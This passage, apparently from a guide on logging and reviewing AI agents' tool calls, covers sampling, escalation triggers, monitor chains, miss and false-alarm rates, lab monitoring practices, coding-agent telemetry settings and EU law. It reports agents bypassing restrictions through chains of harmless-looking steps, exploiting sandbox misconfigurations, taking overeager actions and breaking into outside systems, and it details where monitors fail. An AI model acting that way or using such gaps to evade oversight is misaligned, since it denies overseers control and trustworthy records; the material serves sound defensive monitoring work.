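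### Random selection

All the other triggers depend on somebody's idea of what trouble looks like. Random selection doesn't, so it can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

If the shop stores each call in full with probability p, it misses all of n harmful calls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02 and n = 20, that is about 33%. At that rate, it would take 114 harmful calls to reach a 90% chance. To reach 90% with 20 harmful calls, the shop would have to store about 11% of all calls in full, or about 9 GB a day for the large deployer.

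The formula assumes that the shop selects each call separately. If it selects whole runs, as in the table of triggers, and all 20 harmful calls are in one run, the chance of catching any of them is 2%. Random selection is therefore good at finding faults that recur across many customers, but it will probably miss a disaster confined to one run.

Random selection also lets the shop estimate how often its other rules miss harm. Suppose it reviews 500 randomly selected runs and finds two harmful ones that no other rule matched. The other rules then miss harm in roughly 0.4% of runs, although an estimate based on two cases could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The shop can't make this estimate from escalated runs alone, because its rules already caught those.

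### What has been tested on agents

The evidence for buffers, tail sampling and temporary increases in sampling comes from ordinary software. Some of it should carry over to agents, because a harness produces the same kinds of records as other programs. But an agent that refunds the wrong customer doesn't produce the clear symptoms that ordinary software does, such as an error code or a slow response.

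Among systems for agents, MI9 comes closest to the algorithm described here. When it detects trouble, it first lets the agent continue while collecting more data and asking a person to check risky decisions. Wang, Singhal and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% for a combination of OpenTelemetry and a policy checker. However, language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The test also didn't measure whether the extra data helped anyone understand the violations.

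Sigdel and Baral's test did not use a language model. Neither they nor Wang and Singhal's team raised the level of detail for a working agent and measured how much this helped an investigator. For now, the case for logging an agent in more detail when a policy calls for it rests on storage calculations and experience with other software.

The shop can at least test its own rules by running them over old traces to see which would have matched. This works better for logging rules than for blocking rules. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, points out that no log shows what would have happened after a stricter rule stopped a run. A logging rule doesn't stop anything, so the old trace is still a fair test. But the shop can't test a rule about refund amounts on Level 1 records.

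### Flapping, floods and forgotten rules

Suppose the shop raises the level when its agent issues more than ten refunds in an hour, and on a busy afternoon the count moves between nine and eleven. The level will rise and fall every few minutes, which engineers call flapping, and the log will have detail for some conversations but not for others just like them. The usual fix is two thresholds, so that the level rises above ten refunds and returns to normal only below six. A minimum duration also helps.

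AWS limits repeated increases with a cooldown, a period after each increase in which the same rule can't cause another. With a ten-minute cooldown, AWS would record at the higher rate for at most about one minute in every ten. This controls the cost, but it would leave gaps in the detailed record of a suspicious agent when that detail is most needed. The algorithm above instead extends an open escalation, and the shop can limit the cost with a daily quota.

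A quota is also the main defence against triggers that fire too often. If the payment company's service fails for an afternoon, a rule that escalates failed refunds will match every refund conversation. If those are half of all runs, the large deployer will store data at a rate of 40 GB a day instead of 1.8. Each rule should have its own quota, so that a faulty one can't use up the others' space. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests and two normal ones that fired on 0.1% and 1%. Hindsight still saved nearly every trace for the normal triggers and gave the faulty one whatever capacity was left. When a rule exceeds its quota, the shop should choose at random which runs to keep. If it kept only the first ones, an attacker could fill the quota with harmless denials before trying anything serious.

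*RATION* reduces interruptions by multiplying a threshold by 1.5 each time it intervenes. If the shop did this with its $200 rule, forty $99 refunds to one account would set off eight alerts instead of 38. But the threshold would then be more than $5,000, and the next thief could take thousands of dollars before setting off an alert, so the shop would need to reset it every day. The shop should also keep the level of detail raised between alerts.

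Old rules cause the same problem more slowly. After an incident, somebody adds a rule to watch for a repeat, and nobody removes it. Twenty such rules that each escalate a different 0.5% of runs would bring the total to 10%, or 8.2 GB a day for the large deployer. Elastic warns that tail sampling settings rest on assumptions about how long and how large traces are, and that these assumptions can become outdated as the software changes. A rule that flags refunds above $90 as unusual also becomes outdated once the shop starts selling more expensive goods.

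Each rule should therefore have an owner and expire on a set date unless the owner renews it. Before renewing a rule, the owner can check how often it matched and whether anyone used the extra detail. OpenTelemetry's tail sampling software already counts the traces that each rule selects. A rule that never matches may still be needed for a rare event, or it may have stopped working when somebody renamed the refund tool. The owner can check whether it still works by sending a test call that should trigger it.

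## How the records are reviewed

The large deployer in the earlier illustration makes 400,000 tool calls a day. If a person spent ten seconds on each record, reading one day's log would take about 1,100 hours. Deployers therefore need a chain of reviewers. Fixed rules check every record, a language model reads the traces the rules select, and a person decides what to do about the ones the model flags.

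### From a record to a decision

Suppose the shop's agent reads account 20817 and then emails an address that isn't on it. A fixed rule detects the mismatch and selects the run for review. The reviewing model reads the trace, finds that the customer had asked for her receipt at her work address, and closes the case. In another run, the trace contains no such request, and the address comes from an order's delivery notes. The model raises an alert and lists the records behind it. A person at the shop then decides whether to stop the agent, warn the customer or change the email tool.

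A rule costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, but it can't interpret what the customer wrote. A model can interpret it, although each reading costs money and a second may give a different verdict. A person can also phone the customer, check with the payment company and cancel a key.

A harmful run is acted on only if every stage of the review catches it. If the rules select 90% of harmful runs, the model flags 80% of those, and the person recognises 90% of the harmful runs the model flags, the review catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of all harmful runs. An extra filter can reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a harmful run that an earlier stage missed.

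Anthropic has published figures for a chain of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules allow calls that only read files or that edit files inside the user's project. A language model checks most other calls before they run. It first answers only yes or no on whether to block, and Anthropic instructed it to lean towards blocking at this stage. If the answer is yes, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision. A person steps in only after three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session.

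| Anthropic's test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false blocks, but it also let through more overeager actions, which are actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same thing could happen at the shop if a customer wrote "please sort this out" and the agent closed her account.

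The miss rate could be very different on another test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of a stress test, reports that the system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. The stress test used artificial scenarios, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from its employees' sessions. A deployer should measure the rate on its own agent before relying on either figure.

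The miss rate also depends on what the model reads. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the tool calls, but removes the tool results and the agent's own text so that planted instructions and the agent's justifications can't sway it. In Anthropic's tests, including that material made the model worse at catching overeager actions. But without the tool results, the model can't check where a tool call's argument came from. If a customer asks for a refund on "my last order" and the agent refunds order 5562 instead of 5526, only the result of the account lookup would show the mistake.

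### Before the action, minutes later or months later

| Time of review | Delay | Main cost | What the shop can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | None, because the call waits | A model reading for each selected call, and a slower agent | The action itself |
| Soon after the action | Minutes to an hour | Model readings, and staff on call | Further actions by the same agent |
| Periodic search | Days to months | A pass over stored records, which the shop can limit to a sample | The same fault in later runs |

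Only review before the action can stop an email from going out, but a false block interferes with legitimate work. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a run of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. Anthropic therefore doesn't end the run when its system blocks a call. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so a false block usually leads to one retry.

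Reviewing a call a few minutes after it runs doesn't delay the agent, and the review can take the call's result into account. Its value depends on how fast the agent can do more damage. If an agent issues a $99 refund to a fraudster every 30 seconds, a delay of half an hour costs the shop $5,940. The same delay matters little for an agent that drafts replies for a clerk to send the next morning.

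A periodic search suits slow harms, such as the bias in the earlier hiring example, and problems the deployer has only just learned about. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the search found no run that had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of. Anthropic said it was fixing them.

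The shop can use all three. It could have a model check refunds close to the limit before they go through, review the other refunds within minutes, and search for patterns once a month.

### Using rules to choose what the model reads

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests how much a deployer saves by having a model audit only the actions that rules select. The rules match either the pending action alone or a sequence of records, similar to the argument-pattern and sequence triggers in the previous section.

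When an action matches a rule, the system holds it while a model reads the task, the agent's most recent records and a description of the rule. The model then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and shuts down the agent.

Unlike those triggers, these rules only raise the level of scrutiny, because the system already records everything, including the agent's reasoning. They reduce how often a model has to read the records, but they don't reduce storage or protect customers' privacy.

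Zhang, Yang and Xu did not write the final rules by hand. They started with one rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out, along with general instructions for the auditing model. A language model then revised both the rules and the instructions in five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms from 80 runs. They accepted a revision only if it increased

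J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs the system flags, and FPR is the share of harmless runs it flags. C is the average number of tokens the audits use per run, C₀ is that average for the starting version, and λ sets the weight of token use in the score. With λ at 0.1, the starting version scored 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the score was 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3, or about 0.829.

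The final test replayed 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Of these runs, 81 were harmful, and none of the tasks had been used for tuning.

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
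| Starting rules and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and detected 59 harmful runs instead of 66. The untuned version did far worse than either, although it audited most of the actions. This suggests that much of the improvement came from better instructions to the auditing model rather than from better rules.

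Auditing every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned version missed. In five of them, the rules skipped the action that mattered. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark had recorded by the element's number on the page instead of the button's text, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model audited the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

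Fourteen of the 59 detections are also less impressive than they look, because they rest only on refusals by the provider's own safety filters. The filters refused to process 15 of the tuned version's 347 audit requests, and the experiment counted each refusal as an alarm. Without those 14 detections, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. In one case, the filter blocked a task that asked for screenshots "silently" but accepted the request once that word was removed. Deployers need a rule for when an auditing model refuses to read suspicious traces, and Zhang, Yang and Xu recommend treating a refusal as an alarm.

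The false-alarm rate of 5.9% is also uncertain because it is based on only 68 harmless runs, four of which were flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the tuned version detected 78.0% of harmful runs but flagged 24.2% of harmless ones, twice the untuned version's 12.1%. Several of those harmless runs were flagged because they accumulated three suspicious verdicts. Removing the three-verdict rule would have prevented five false alarms on the validation set but missed two more harmful runs. On the test set, it would have prevented one false alarm but missed eight more harmful runs.

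The test runs were probably easier to judge than real ones, because the experiment excluded failed attempts and runs on which the benchmark's automatic checker and a language model gave different verdicts.

Zhang, Yang and Xu also built two small multi-agent systems. In the first, an outsider tries to obtain a secret key, and in the second, a compromised agent tries to have a database destroyed. Their method flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, with 82% fewer tokens in the first system and 86% fewer in the second. However, they say future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

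All these results assume that an attacker cannot delete, change or forge the records.

### One harmful run in a thousand

More than half of the test runs were harmful, so nearly every alarm was correct: 59 of the 63 flagged runs. Harm should be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a deployer's agents complete 100,000 runs and one in 1,000 is harmful. At the measured rates,

true alerts = 0.728 × 100 ≈ 73

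false alerts = 0.059 × 99,900 ≈ 5,900

Only about one alert in 82 is genuine. With the same monitor accuracy, the proportion of genuine alerts would be one in nine if one run in 100 were harmful, and about one in 800 if one run in 10,000 were harmful.

J doesn't reflect this, because it weights detection and false alarms equally. If a revision raises detection by 20 percentage points and false alarms by 10, and the token cost stays the same, J goes up by 0.10. In the 100,000 runs, the revision finds 20 more harmful ones and produces 9,990 more false alerts. A deployer that tunes its rules this way should give false alarms a weight that reflects how rare harm is.

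In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that when a monitor reads a model's reasoning, being able to detect something in one trace is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. He concludes that such monitoring offers little practical protection. The calculation supports his distinction, but how much protection the monitoring offers depends on how many false alerts a later stage can remove.

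Anthropic's second check kept about 5% of the false blocks and 89% of the correct ones. If another check did equally well on the 5,967 alerts here, it would leave about 65 true alerts and 277 false ones, so nearly one in five would be true. This rough estimate is probably optimistic, because the auditing model in Zhang, Yang and Xu's system already examines each action in context, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

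### What review costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring agents costs too much even after the deployer has paid to store the logs, because the models and people that review the logs are expensive. The example of 100,000 runs shows which cost is larger if tokens cost $3 per million, a reviewer costs $30 an hour, and each alert takes ten minutes to review. These three figures are invented.

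| | Audit every action | Tuned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged, out of 100 | 82 | 73 |
| False alerts | 11,800 | 5,900 |
| Cost of the model | $14,300 | $4,400 |
| Reviewers' time | 1,980 hours | 990 hours |
| Cost of the reviewers | $59,400 | $29,800 |

In both cases, the people cost several times as much as the model. Computing costs can also fall quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's filters for policy violations in model outputs at first added 23% to the cost of running the model, but only about 1% once a light check covered all the traffic and the expensive analysis ran only on what that check flagged. The cost argument therefore applies most strongly to human review, and a deployer can reduce that cost most by reducing false alarms.

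Srikumar and Nguyen's remedy is to monitor more closely where the stakes are higher. Suppose the deployer reviews only its 20,000 riskiest runs, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. At the same rates, it gets about 58 true alerts and 1,175 false ones, so about one in 21 alerts is genuine instead of one in 82. This review cannot find the other 20 harmful runs, but checking a random sample of the unreviewed runs would show whether 20 was a good estimate.

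### Too many alerts for the reviewers

A company that doesn't have 990 hours for review will leave some alerts unread. Suppose its reviewers have time to read only 1,000 alerts, chosen at random. With the tuned rules, those will include about 12 of the 100 harmful runs. If the model audits every action, it flags more of the harmful runs but raises twice as many alerts, so a random 1,000 will include only about seven.

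Computer security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among these professionals. Reviewing what agents do can be even harder, because the reviewer may have to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of the business. A security analyst can tell that a refund went to the wrong account, but may not know whether the returns policy allowed a refund.

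People also become less careful when nearly everything they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those.

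Anthropic ran this test on its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and approving a command during a task is different from investigating an alert. But the decline over a session is a good reason not to give one person hundreds of alerts in a row.

To make its reviewers' work manageable, the shop can group alerts by cause, so that an outage at the payment company produces one alert instead of 500. It can also show reviewers a $500 refund before a $5 one. Each alert should include the records that led to it, so that the reviewer doesn't have to look for them.

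A monitor can stop working unnoticed, so the shop should test it regularly with traces known to be harmful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's risk disclosures, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier that the company had not noticed earlier. That gap concerned chemical and biological risks rather than tool calls, but a monitor for refunds could fail in the same way.

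### How the laboratories review their own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model sometimes got around a restriction through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so checking one action at a time was not enough. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole trace as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

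OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The post gives no numbers, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Asking the user makes sense at OpenAI, where the user is an employee who knows what the task was. It would not work for the shop's refunds, because the user is the customer who receives the money. The shop would have to send those alerts to its own staff.

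In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's technical report on a July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, gives the goal as covering every workload in which a model is connected to tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring was already mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It was also mandatory for all use of Astra, a more advanced model, with tools.

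In the first stage of this system, detectors read the model's internal activity, rather than records, at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the order of events. An organization that reaches its model through a provider has no access to that internal activity, so its own review process has to start with the log.

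OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something concerning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because an overworked reviewer who can't decide will stop the agent rather than let it continue. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass between detection and the pause, during which the agent can make many tool calls.

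OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. The post doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't repeat the base-rate calculation for OpenAI's system. Google DeepMind's June roadmap, as described in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, also increases safeguards as a model's capabilities grow, first studying what agents do, then issuing alerts, and then stopping an agent in real time.

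Anthropic acknowledged at the end of August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews only afterwards, on a sample of transcripts. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring, which runs afterwards, to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

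Anthropic's post also describes a failure at the last stage, human review. Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks used to train models, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. The environments stayed in training longer than they should have, and Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A shop's reviewers could make the same mistake with a genuine refund alert after dozens of false ones. To find out how often this happens, the shop can have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

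## Who sets the logging policy

The shop can require a detailed record of every refund, but it can enforce this only in software that it controls. Six parties influence what gets recorded about the $40 refund:

| Party | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Whether to store the requests that reach its servers, and for how long | Deletes each conversation after replying |
| Agent developer | What the software can record, and what it records by default | Leaves out tool arguments unless a customer turns them on |
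| Deployer | Which features to turn on, where records go, how long they stay and who reads them | Keeps refund records at Level 3 for a year |
| Tool owner | What its own service logs, and which agents it accepts | Refuses payment requests from unidentified agents |
| User | What to tell the agent and, on her own computer, often the settings too | Turns off the export of her prompts |
| Regulator | The least that others must keep and the most they may keep | Requires six months of logs |

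Each party that keeps a log has its own copy of the data. If the shop promises to delete a customer's data after 30 days, the promise covers only the shop's copy, unless its contracts require the model provider and the payment company to do the same.

The user's influence varies the most. A customer can't change a shop's log at all, while a programmer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop can change nearly everything. An employee who uses her employer's agent falls in between, and what she can change depends on the product.

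### What two coding agents let each party change

The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can export records to a collector, a server that the deployer chooses. This export is off by default in both. Turning it on or off doesn't necessarily affect what the two companies receive. For example, *Monitoring*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, treats the company's own operational telemetry as a separate system.

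After somebody turns on the export in Claude Code, five more switches control the content. All five are off by default:

| Switch | What it adds | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, tool arguments and the names of MCP tools | 2 |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | What goes into and comes out of each tool, up to 60 KB by default | 3 |
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text that the user types | Part of 4 |
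| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The model's replies | Part of 4 |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Every request to the model and its reply, including the conversation so far | 4 |

The log includes the names of most MCP tools only if the first switch is on. That switch also adds the arguments, so a deployer can't log these tools at Level 1. If nobody sets the switch for the model's replies, it copies the setting for the user's prompts, so turning on logging for prompts also turns it on for replies.

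In Claude Code, an administrator can distribute a managed settings file that takes precedence over a programmer's own settings. If the file names a collector for the records, Claude Code removes any other destination the programmer has set. The programmer can still turn off one kind of record, or send it to her own screen, unless the file also sets the exporter, the component that sends the records.

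The strength of this lock depends on the software version. Before version 2.1.217, a programmer could redirect one kind of record to a different collector even if the administrator's settings file specified where to send it. A similar gap in a beta tracing feature lasted until version 2.1.251. A company with old installations may therefore have less control than its settings file suggests.

Anthropic's sample file turns on the export but doesn't set the content switches. The programmer's own setting usually applies where the file has none, so a company that wants to keep prompts out of its log should turn the prompt switch off in the file.

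Codex also hides the user's prompts by default, but it treats tool output differently. The record of a tool's result includes a snippet of the output, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. A deployer that turns on the export and leaves prompts hidden could still collect part of a customer file that the agent opened.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two ways administrators can control Codex. Requirements are rules that users can't override. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts. The requirements cover security settings such as which commands need approval, but the documentation puts the telemetry settings in its example of managed defaults. It also recommends using managed configuration to "pin" telemetry, but that word is too strong for defaults that users can change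 during a session.

An administrator who needs a firmer minimum could use a managed hook, a script that Codex runs at a set point, such as before each shell command. The script could write its own log entry, and requirements can force hooks on even if a user has disabled them. Codex doesn't distribute the script, so the administrator has to install it on every machine.

Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers and store a signed copy. If the fetch fails and there is no valid stored copy, Codex runs without those requirements. The administrator can reduce this risk by also putting a requirements file on each machine.

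A software project can include its own Codex settings, but OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* says Codex ignores any telemetry settings among them. Otherwise, a programmer who downloaded a stranger's project and marked it as trusted could have her records sent to the stranger.

Whether administrators can set up monitoring can also depend on the subscription. In Cowork, another Anthropic agent, they set it up for the whole organization, but only on the Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for that product.

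### When the client chooses the level

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client that calls the tool sets the logging level. An MCP server can send log messages to the client, and the client sets the minimum severity of the messages it receives. If the client sets the minimum to "warning", the server leaves out routine messages.

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed `logging/setLevel`, the separate request that clients used to set the log level (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). The client now names a level in each request, and the server must not send log messages about a request that doesn't name one. This would suit escalation, because the shop could ask for debugging messages only when its agent retries a refund.

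However, the client controls only the messages it receives. The payment company can still log every request in full on its own machines, and the shop can't force it to send anything useful. Severity also differs from the 0 to 4 scale used here, because a "debug" message contains whatever the tool's developer chose to put in it, which could be one word or a customer's whole file.

The project has also deprecated the feature and advises against using it in new software, according to a post on its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, and Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a guide for PHP developers, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. The old request still works on connections that use the November 2025 version or earlier, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. The recommended replacements are OpenTelemetry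 and, for tools that run on the agent's own machine, the program's error output. With either replacement, the protocol no longer carries the client's choice of level, so the shop and the tool owner have to agree on it some other way.

### Floors and ceilings

When several parties have a legitimate interest in the log, none of them should be able to set the level alone. A floor is a minimum that others can raise but not lower. A ceiling is a maximum that others can lower but not raise. If F is the highest floor that applies to a call, C is the lowest ceiling, and r is the level that somebody requests, then

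level = min(C, max(F, r))

as long as F is no higher than C. Suppose the shop's security team sets a floor of 2 for refunds and its privacy officer sets a ceiling of 3. If an engineer asks for Level 1 to save storage, she gets Level 2. If she asks for Level 4 to find a bug, she gets Level 3.

Codex has a similar mechanism for commands. An administrator's rules can forbid a command or require approval for it, but they can't allow one. They combine with the user's rules, and the strictest decision applies, so users can add restrictions but can't loosen the administrator's.

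If an employee belongs to two Codex user groups with different requirements, Codex applies only the first matching group's requirements and doesn't fill the gaps from the second. A logging floor that worked this way could disappear when somebody joined another team. When several groups' logging policies cover the same person, the highest floor and the lowest ceiling should therefore apply.

The formula gives a misleading result when a floor is above a ceiling. With a floor of 3 and a ceiling of 2, it returns 2, which is below the floor, and gives no warning. The software that loads the policy should reject this combination so that people have to settle the conflict before the agent runs.

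Many such conflicts arise only because a single logging level covers several separate choices. Suppose the finance team needs proof that each refund arrived, which means Level 3, while the privacy officer wants nothing above Level 2 because tool results may contain a customer's address. Finance needs only the payment reference and the privacy officer objects only to the address, so a policy that sets floors and ceilings for individual fields can satisfy both. The policy can also set retention and access separately, since the law may require the shop to keep a record for six months without requiring it to let every engineer read that record.

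### A dispute over a coding agent

Suppose the shop's programmers use Claude Code. The agent once pasted a database password into a command, so the head of security wants to log every session in full. The model provider offers a zero-retention contract, under which it stores no prompts or replies. One programmer objects to full logging because she sometimes asks the agent for help with private messages, such as one to her manager about a medical appointment.

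The provider's offer doesn't conflict with the security plan, because it covers only the provider's copy and the shop can still keep its own log. According to Chan and colleagues, companies by 2024 also offered to delete data after a set time and promised not to train on it. These assurances don't stop the shop from keeping a log either. The provider's offer doesn't help the programmer much, because she is mainly worried about her colleagues.

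Under zero retention, if the harness drops a record, the shop can't ask the provider for a second copy to compare. The shop should also check the contract for exceptions, such as short-term storage to detect abuse.

The real conflict is between the head of security and the programmer. Finding passwords in commands requires the commands, but not the conversations that led to them. The shop could therefore agree on these rules:

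- Every command and its arguments go into the log, and no programmer can turn this off.
- Prompts and replies stay out of the log.
- If there is a specific suspicion, the head of security and the privacy officer can together turn on full logging for one programmer for up to a day. They tell her afterwards.
- Managers can't use the log to judge anyone's performance.

In Claude Code, the administrator would set the collector and exporter in the managed file, turn on the switch for tool details and turn off the other four. No trigger can flip these switches automatically, so full logging for one programmer would require changing her settings.

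Neither side gets everything it wants. The log won't record any hidden instruction in a downloaded file. And if the programmer asks the agent to save her message to a file, the message becomes a tool argument and is logged anyway. The shop can redact some of this, but it would do better to give its staff a separate, unlogged assistant for private matters.

### Changing the policy

Anyone who can change the logging policy can hide an agent's actions or expose its users' private data. The usual advice is to require two approvers for a change, but their roles matter more than their number, because two engineers on the team that runs the agent might both prefer a smaller log. Someone who investigates incidents should have to approve any reduction in the minimum that must be logged, and someone responsible for privacy should have to approve any increase in the maximum that may be logged.

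In an emergency, one person should be able to change what is logged right away, and a second person can review the decision the next day. If an agent is misusing refunds, the first person should be able to raise the logging level, up to the ceiling, and the increase should expire automatically. If the log is collecting passwords, they should be able to stop it from storing content while it continues to record metadata.

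The shop should give each version of the policy a number and log every change to it:

```
changed       2026-10-06 09:12:30 UTC
policy        version 41, replaces version 40
change        keep the text of emails for 90 days, previously 30
reason        disputes about promised refunds often arrive after 30 days
proposed by   head of customer service
approved by   head of security, privacy officer
applies to    emails sent from 2026-10-07
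review by     2027-01-06
```

The "applies to" line is there because a policy can't restore data that the shop has already deleted, and because customers who wrote under the old policy may have relied on its 30-day limit. People who can edit the policy shouldn't be able to edit this log, because they could then lower the logging level for an hour, raise it again and delete the entries for both changes.

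An agent may also have run with settings that differ from the approved policy. Its machine may have missed an update, or the agent may have started without the policy, as Codex does when it can't fetch its requirements. OpenAI recommends regularly comparing users' local settings with the managed policy. A more direct method is for the harness to log the settings in force and its own version number at the start of each run. Codex already does this for some settings, since its event for the start of a conversation includes the rules on approvals and on what the agent can access. If that record is missing or contains an old policy number, an investigator can't assume that the current rules applied.

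### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems and has no separate logging rules for agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The category covers listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Three provisions deal with logs:

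| Provision | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The system's provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change this period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

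Under Article 12, the logs are for identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and for monitoring it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who checked the results. A deployer can't tell from Article 12 whether it needs Level 2 or Level 4, but a log without the tool-call arguments often wouldn't show how a risk arose.

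The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because customer service isn't among the listed uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on this kind of case, in which a company builds a recruitment system on somebody else's language model. They explain that the company building the system is responsible for its compliance, although it may depend on the model's developer for technical information.

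The Act's use of "provider" can confuse readers. If the shop builds a recruitment agent on a Claude or GPT model, it is both the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system. A zero-retention contract with the model's developer doesn't release the shop from its duty to keep logs.

A product's longest retention setting may also be too short. Celigo keeps records for at most 180 days, but six months is always at least 181 days, so a deployer of a high-risk system would have to copy the records elsewhere before Celigo deleted them.

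The listed uses also include software that monitors and evaluates workers. A model that reads coding traces to find leaked passwords probably isn't covered, but one that ranks programmers by how well they use the agent could itself be a high-risk system. This is another reason for the shop to keep performance reviews out of its logging policy.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses in August 2026, but a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

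The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to any agent whose logs contain personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Its data-minimization rule limits personal data to what is "necessary" for a stated purpose, and a related rule limits how long a company can keep it. "Settling refund disputes, which customers can raise for 90 days" is a better purpose than "it might be useful one day" because a shop can use it to decide which fields to keep and when to delete them.

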